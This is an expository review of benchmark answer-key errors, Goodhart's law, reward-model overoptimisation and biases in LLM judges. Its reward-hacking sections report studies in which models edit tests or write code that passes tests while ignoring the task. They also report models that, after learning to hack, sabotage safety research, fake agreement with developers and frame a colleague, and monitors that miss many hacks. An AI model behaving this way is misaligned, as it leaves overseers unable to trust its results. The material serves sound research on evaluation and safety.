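The MMLU result may not hold for harder questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models unanimously disagreed with the key on 6 of 198 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In two cases the models were right, but the grading program had failed to recognise their wording. In the other four, the paper judged that the models shared a mistake, so anyone who treated unanimity as proof of a wrong key would have changed four correct answers. In one chemistry question, for example, all four models gave the energy per mole while the key gave it per gram.

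*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) counted 13.4% to 22.3% of unanimous answers as wrong on three medical benchmarks, and 79% on a fourth, much harder one. The answer key may be wrong for some of these, but probably not for most of the 79%. Presenting evidence against the agreed answer helped a little, overturning 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers on the first three benchmarks and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

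Adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that three models unanimously contradicted the label on 8.9% of questions in MMStar, a test about images. When two of the models were both marked wrong on a question, they had chosen the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% when the questions were shuffled. The gap overstates how often the models share mistakes, because two models that are both right also agree when the answer key is wrong.

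A model can also check answer keys. *From Small to Large* gave 612 medical questions to Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each one and then judged whether the answer key was correct. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection.

| Group of questions | Number checked | First objections | Objections that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 |
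| All twelve models missed it | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| All twelve models answered correctly (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor did not know which group a question came from, so the last row shows that it wasn't objecting at random. But no doctor has confirmed the 125 objections. Although the auditor found no faulty keys in a sample of 60 questions that every model answered "correctly", up to about 5% of such questions could still have one.

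### Program tests as answer keys

For a coding benchmark, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run the model's code. SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from a public software project and the code from before the fix, then runs tests from the change that originally fixed the problem. The model never sees them. Some of the tests check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

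By early 2026 the best score had stalled at about 81%, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

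- **Narrow tests** (35.5%) insist on one way of writing the solution. One task asks for a tool in the pylint project to show the type hints in a program's code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before any test ran.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for something the task didn't request. The original fix for a function in sympy, a mathematics library, dealt with three reported problems. The task describes one of them, but its tests cover all three.
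- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are a common reason for failing. If the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

OpenAI also found that models could reproduce all or part of some published fixes. It gave GPT-5 information about each task's fix and had it prompt three models for details, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID. A separate judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. The experiment shows that each model had been trained on some of the tasks, but it didn't measure how many points this added to the model's score.

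Narrow tests make that kind of memory more valuable. One task in Django, a web framework, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced a parameter with that name. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. A better programmer who had never seen the fixes would have scored lower on those tasks.

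OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

### Agents and engineers audit SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task before they saw the automatic analysis.

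The agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers and agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases that the agents had classified. They differed most on tests that check too little of the requested change, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

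The "broken" category also includes faults with opposite effects on scores. Tests that check too little raise scores by passing bad code, while tests that are too narrow lower them by rejecting correct code. The 30% figure alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's benchmark score is too high or too low.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for publishing the finding without saying which tasks were broken. He wants every leaderboard to include a record of how people audited its tasks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Researchers have no shared list of broken tasks, so they make their own. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed 113 tasks with public evidence of a fault, only one of which came from OpenAI's audit.

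In October 2026 a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The team reports that it repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*).

| Main fault | Usual effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task doesn't state | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| The task contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
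| The grading software or its setup fails | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Too high | 1 | 33 |
| The task gives away the solution | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, such as a change to run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. Even before the repair, the tests for many of those tasks may have graded most solutions correctly.

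Here the engineers rejected the AI auditors' complaints about 45 of 200 flagged tasks, most often the complaint that a task gave away its solution. In OpenAI's audit, by contrast, the engineers found more faults than the agents. Human review can therefore raise or lower the number of faults found, depending on what the automatic stage looks for.

Engineers tested each rewritten task by giving it to a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the fix. They kept the new wording only if the colleague's code passed the hidden tests. A pass is good evidence that a competent programmer can solve the task from its description, though another correct solution might still fail the tests.

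### Loosening and tightening the tests

Under Zhu and colleagues' rule for agent benchmarks, the grader should report success if and only if the agent succeeded. This rule is hard to meet with tests written for one particular fix. Researchers have tried to measure, across whole benchmarks, how often graders accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that are too strict. They prompted two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent programmers who had read only the task, and to judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They flagged a task only if both models rated its tests too strict. On 206 held-out validation tasks, this method flagged 89% of those that people had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. The "fine" tasks were ones that nearly all leading agents solved,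 so the false-alarm rate could be higher on difficult tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best agent systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove that their tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed.

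Loosening any test will let some bad code through. To allow for this, they also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of failed solutions then passed, compared with 61% for the flagged tests. The gap suggests that strict tests had rejected many correct solutions, but some of the 61% may be bad code that passed only because the tests were looser. Counting all 61% as correct would raise the systems' scores by 7 to 12 percentage points.

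Tests that are too weak cause the opposite problem. SWE-ABS, a project that adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that the original tests had passed, or about 20%. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the project's builders first had to revise or delete new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required behaviour specific to the original fix.

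*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. It counted a test as too strict only if a real alternative solution failed the test when run. A model's opinion alone was not enough. Two families of models checked each other's examples and debated the disputed ones. They judged the tests too strict in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, including 128 where only one family supported that verdict. Running the code proves that the test rejects the alternative, but the models still had to judge whether the alternative was correct. Repairing the faults was harder than finding them, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

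### Is cleaning worth the cost?

Correcting a test can change the ranking of models a lot or hardly at all. Cleaning ImageNet left the ranking almost unchanged. So did removing the 125 disputed medical questions, although it raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and put one DeepSeek model narrowly ahead of another it had tied with. But in Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, revising the flawed questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second. All 30 leading systems changed rank under SWE-ABS's stricter tests.

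Errors in an answer key matter more as scores approach 100%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, they can explain at most 3 of the 40 points lost by a model scoring 60%, but up to 3 of the 4 points lost by a model scoring 96%. When several models score that high, a few errors can change their ranking. Even if the ranking stays the same, the errors matter to a buyer who needs a model that is right 95% of the time, because that buyer relies on the score itself.

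For training data, the money may do more good if it buys extra labels. Suppose a developer wants to measure how two groups differ on a yes-or-no label, with about as many yeses as noes, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. The errors shrink the apparent difference by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so reaching the same precision takes about

1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

times as many labels. With 20% of labels wrong, the developer needs 2.8 times as many. If a carefully checked label costs five times as much as an unchecked one, the unchecked labels are the better purchase. With 40% wrong, the developer needs 25 times as many, and checking is cheaper.

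Experiments with real models show a similar pattern. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that re-checking old labels became more valuable than collecting new examples as the error rate rose. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared ways to split a fixed budget between weak and good labels. For one training method, when weak labels cost one cent each, it was best to buy mostly or only weak labels with budgets of up to about $1,000, and only good labels with about $4,000. When weak labels cost 50 cents each, buying only good labels was best at about $1,000.

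Cleaning training data can also have little effect. When Gröger and colleagues removed problem images from the training sets of five datasets as well as the test sets, typical scores changed by less than one point compared with cleaning the test sets alone.

This argument doesn't apply to test sets. Wrong answer keys lower even a perfect model's score, and adding questions only measures that wrong score more precisely. Northcutt and colleagues therefore recommend paying for accurate test labels even when the budget allows only rough ones for training.

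A more serious objection is that cleaning a benchmark with a model's help may favour that model. To find faults in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. They would have been more likely to miss a fault that affected only another company's model. Claude Opus 5 came first on the repaired benchmark with 99.4%, as the objection would predict, but GPT-5.6-Sol came sixth with 95.5%. The scores alone can't show whether Claude gained an advantage. Using several unrelated models to look for faults reduces the risk, but they may still miss some of the same faults.

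Auditing only the answers marked wrong biases the result too. Suppose a test has 50 wrong answer keys, and a model's answers match ten of them. An audit of the answers marked wrong can find the other 40 faulty keys but not those ten, so the model keeps ten points for wrong answers and its corrected score is too high. To estimate how many such errors remain, auditors need to check a random sample of the answers marked right.

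## What happens to a proxy when a model is trained to maximise it, 2022 to 2026

A few wrong answers in a test's answer key cause a small error in a model's score. They can do more damage if developers train a model to raise that score, because the training then favours any answer that earns credit, including wrong answers that the key marks as correct. The target outcome may improve more slowly than the proxy, stop improving or get worse.

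### High scores are partly luck

Suppose that a proxy *P* and a target *T* both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that they are jointly normal, and that their correlation is *r*. The target is then the sum of two parts,

*T* = *rP* + √(1 − *r*²) × *U*,

where *U* is random variation that averages 0 and is independent of *P*. Among all the cases in which the proxy equals *p*, *U* still averages 0, which leaves

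E[*T* | *P* = *p*] = *rp*.

If the support firm's proxy had a correlation of 0.5 with the target, the firm should therefore expect a draft reply that scored three standard deviations above average on the proxy to be 1.5 standard deviations above average on the target. About 4% of such replies would be worse than average.

The score exaggerates the reply's quality because a reply usually needs both quality and luck to score that high. But a reply that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3, since the expected target rises by half a point for each point of the proxy. In this simplest case, choosing more strictly always raises the expected target, so the target can fall only if the proxy has some other flaw.

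### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described four ways in which pursuing a proxy can break the proxy's link with the target. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, and the other examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
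|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | A team drafts basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The proxy relates to the target differently at extreme values | Instruments under-read winds stronger than their design limit, so their top readings no longer predict damage as before |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without affecting the target | A teacher changes pupils' grades, which teaches them nothing |
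| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the proxy | In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

The regressional variant is the easiest to correct. Anyone who knows *r* can multiply the score by it, as in the derivation above. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the outcome looks sound in all the ordinary cases checked.

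*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law described, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The first objection is fair, because height still correlates with basketball ability when one tall player turns out to be mediocre. But distinguishing the two variants is useful in practice, because shrinking a score towards the average corrects for luck but doesn't stop people from breeding cobras to collect a bounty.

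### One bad score in a thousand

Whether stricter selection helps also depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Errors have a heavy tail if extreme ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. In an invented example, a developer samples several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The answers' true quality is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer can use one of two graders:

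- The noisy grader adds a normally distributed error to every score, and its errors vary as much as quality does.
- The glitchy grader is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. To the remaining one, whatever its quality, it adds a bonus that can be anything from a hundred points to many millions.

| Answers sampled | Average quality of the noisy grader's choice | Average quality of the glitchy grader's choice |
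|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The glitchy grader is the better choice for up to about 300 answers. With 10,000 answers, the sample almost certainly contains a glitch, and the answer with the largest bonus wins with an enormous score. On average, that answer is no better than one picked at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both columns, assuming that the error is independent of the target. If the error has a much heavier tail than the target, raising the required score eventually brings the expected value of the target back to its ordinary average. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected value keeps rising, provided the target has no upper limit.

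Kwa and colleagues also examined a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model. When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while barely differing from the original, by very rarely giving an answer whose reward is far too high. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement in the target. A cap on the reward would prevent this failure.

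They tested two open-source reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is reassuring, but their guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between proxy and target among only the top-scoring cases. They call the law weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the target's, it can turn negative. As a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of cases, and selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign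 Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to errors that depend on the target.

A validation study that reports one correlation across ordinary cases therefore can't settle how hard anyone can safely push a proxy.

### Gold reward rises, then falls

Developers of chat assistants often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to raise the reward model's score. Studying what happens to people's actual preferences along the way would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the people:

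1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

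To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where π₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* and π(*y*) is the new one. If every answer the new model gives is ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. (The logarithms are natural, and the unit is the nat.) Gao and colleagues defined the distance *d* as √KL. For best-of-*n* sampling, KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

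The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, and two simple curves fitted it well:

- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold reward over the original model, *α* sets how fast the gain grows at first, and *β* sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both *α* and *β* depend on the reward model's size and data.

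This example uses invented values for best-of-*n* sampling, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2. With 1,000 answers, KL = 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 and *d* = 2.43, so *R* = 2.43 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 0.76.

| Answers sampled | KL | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

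The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), which is 2 here. For reinforcement learning it peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1), so with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.2 the peak is at a distance of 4.5, or a KL of about 20. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar effect, so they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

The best-of-*n* curve was chosen from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models overoptimised less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

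Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the extremal variant. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. Luck alone can't explain the fall, because under the normal model the gold reward should rise whenever the proxy does.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score described a tornado, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold.

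The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the answer about the sponge. The gold model is evidently a proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold scores and what people want, so it may understate the problem.

### Later versions of the curve

Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

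Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

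√min(log *M*, *K*).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can therefore apply only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log *M* by only 40%.

For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A straight line explained 57%. Strongly diminishing returns are therefore better established than the exact formula, which nobody has yet tested with human preferences.

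### Passing the test without doing the task

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score from a grader without doing the task that the grader should check. Coding offers many opportunities for this because many of the tests used to grade programs are faulty. Capping the reward doesn't help here, because tests can only pass or fail a solution, and a fake solution that passes earns as much as a real one.

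Counting hacks in ordinary tasks is hard because someone has to judge whether each passing solution is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that judgement by changing the tests so that they contradicted the task description. In one task, the function should return 2 for a particular input, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Models were told to follow the description over the tests, so any pass was a hack.

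GPT-5 passed 76% of altered SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected the wrong result, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles with one wrong expected result. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that passed the tests but ignored the task description.

Hack rates depended on the setup as well as the model, and small changes to the setup had large effects. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 hacked 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving models a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's.

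Impossible tasks also can't show what a model does when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers that case with realistic multi-step tasks in which models can take a shortcut or do the work.

Another approach is to plant a known flaw in a task so that software can detect when a model exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) did this in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic coding tasks.

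Task difficulty also seems to affect hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models three times on each of twenty tasks, and more of the models tended to attempt hacks on the harder tasks. It also concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. Its detector flagged some of the models' commands in a task about repairing a broken build, but inspecting the build system is an ordinary part of that job. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out hacking on other tasks.

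Training can make hacking much more common. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with graders it could exploit. Its hack rate on impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. They hacked less than the ordinary model on text tasks unlike those in training, but automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their coding hacks.

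### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The models sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and faked agreement with their developers' aims, according to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with wrong tests. Their evaluations included a scenario in which the model, acting as a trading assistant, could gain influence by framing a human colleague. Misconduct increased in the runs where the model learned to hack and stayed about the same in the others.

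Instructions that described hacking as acceptable in the training setting largely prevented it from spreading to other misconduct. The model still learned to hack, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. This suggests that the harm depends partly on whether the training presents hacking as a violation.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model spoke more favourably of hacking in a range of tests, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it behaved worse than a model trained without the documents, so its answers about hacking were a poor proxy for how later training would change it.

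Other attempts to reproduce the spread from reward hacking to wider misconduct have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied open models. The models hacked consistently, but the misconduct varied between models and runs, and the reassuring instructions had no measurable benefit. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without severe misconduct.

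Anthropic trained its models on documents about hacking beforehand, while Jose and Stastny put hints about the flaws in the instructions, and these differences may matter. The evidence supports the claim that hacking can spread to other misconduct, but not that it usually does.

### Checks during and after training

The most useful safeguard is a second measure that plays no part in training. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that introduced the four variants, explains why it works. Let the training proxy be *P*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and the second measure be *P*₂ = *T* + *e*₂, where the two errors average 0 and are independent of each other and of the target. Selecting for a high *P*₁ also selects for a high *e*₁, but it leaves *e*₂ alone, so

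E[*P*₂ | *P*₁ = *p*] = E[*T* | *P*₁ = *p*].

If the first error varies enough to lower the correlation to 0.5, its variance is three times the target's. Answers three standard deviations above average on the training proxy then score 6 on that proxy's own scale. They average 1.5 on the second measure, which is also their true average.

The calculation fails if the errors are related. Two reward models that learned from the same people's choices may both overrate the same answers. Human judgements of a small random sample and program tests hidden from the model are more independent. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests cut successful hacking to near zero, but honest performance also fell. Like a private test set, the second measure becomes less reliable if a developer uses it to choose between many training runs, so the final report needs a third measure.

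Plotting both scores during training shows when the target stops improving. The signal to stop is a second measure that levels off or falls by more than its usual fluctuation. A widening gap between the scores is not enough, because luck alone produces one. In the first example, the gap between the proxy score and the expected target grows from 1.5 to 2 as the proxy score rises from 3 to 4, yet the target is still rising.

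In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early. The stopping point doesn't have to be exact if the curve is smooth. In the worked example, sampling 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 5% of the gain, but with the glitchy grader, sampling 1,000 instead of 100 loses almost half.

A developer can collect new comparisons on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model instead of stopping training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into *k* such rounds would add *βd* log *k* to the gold reward. They assumed the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and did not test this.

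People should also read the highest-scoring outputs, because a proxy's errors are most common there. Suppose the glitchy grader has scored 1,000 answers. Reading 100 of them at random gives about a 10% chance of seeing a glitch, while reading only the top-scoring one gives a 63% chance. Answers on which the two measures disagree most, such as the tornado, are worth reading too.

Tasks that nobody can pass honestly directly test for hacking, but their builders must check that they are impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the original solutions and empty ones against their altered SWE-bench tests, and discarded up to 8.8% of the alterations because an original or empty solution passed. The confirmed hacks can also be used to test monitors. Language models that reviewed the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, so a monitor's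 failure to find hacking is weak evidence that a model completed a complex task honestly.

### Is proxy failure inevitable?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the problem is inherent in any system that pursues goals. They claim that whenever a system rewards or selects by an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They apply the idea to brains, economies and ecosystems.

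The rats in the title lived in colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a reward for each rat's tail. According to an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), tailless rats soon appeared in the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms.

The journal published the article with replies from other researchers. One objected to describing physiology and ecology in terms of "goals" and "agents", and proposed treating proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control, the way a system adjusts to changing conditions. Another disputed the Hanoi example, arguing that counting dead rats was one of many exploitative colonial practices rather than a faulty proxy, and that the French-built sewers had given the rats an ideal home. A third accepted the theory but thought it understated the problem in universities, where people who pursue different proxies make one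 another's proxies worse.

Proxies may also be hard to replace. Institutions often adopted metrics because personal judgement had been unfair, and a proxy may be the only practical option when the goal is too complicated to measure.

Although John and colleagues use the word "inherent", they say that the failure is often partial and that the pressure need not make a measure useless. This is consistent with the mathematical results, in which the target can keep rising under selection if the errors are independent and light-tailed. But those results assume that the errors stay the same as selection continues. Rat catchers changed their methods once they knew what the authorities would pay for, and a model in training changes with every reward. A proxy that was safe at the start may therefore need checking again later.

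## Removing length, style and position from judged comparisons, 2023 to 2026

Most requests to a chat assistant, such as "plan my weekend in Rome", have no answer key, so evaluators often rank assistants by comparing pairs of answers. Developers use the same kind of comparison to train reward models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user asks two unnamed models a question and votes for the better answer. A language model can also judge the answers, which is faster and cheaper.

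In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But they found that the order and length of the answers influenced the verdicts, which Messick would have called construct-irrelevant variance.

### What sways a judge

To test for order bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed a judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time.

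The best judges have improved since then. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B kept 31%. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse half, so order must have had a systematic effect.

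*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested order bias on pairs of identical answers and concluded that it is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie, even though order strongly affected their verdicts on answers that differed slightly.

Soumik's tests of length and formatting are more informative. Both answers in each pair had the same content, but one was either padded to almost three times the length or formatted in Markdown with headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

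| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding caused more problems than order for judges that assess images as well as text.

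People often choose longer answers too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and the model judges preferred it in 64.9%. On overall quality, the gap between models and people was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on users' votes, in which an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of the longer answers were probably better, so these figures don't measure bias alone.

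Measuring whether judges favour their own family of models is harder, because a judge may prefer its family's answers because they are good. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 62.0% of the available points, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's extra support was 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen's answers with its scores for other families' answers, which averaged 46.0%, would suggest a bias of 16 points. The Yi judge's extra support was also 7.6 points, as it gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Its own scores alone would suggest no bias, because it gave other families' answers 50.1%.

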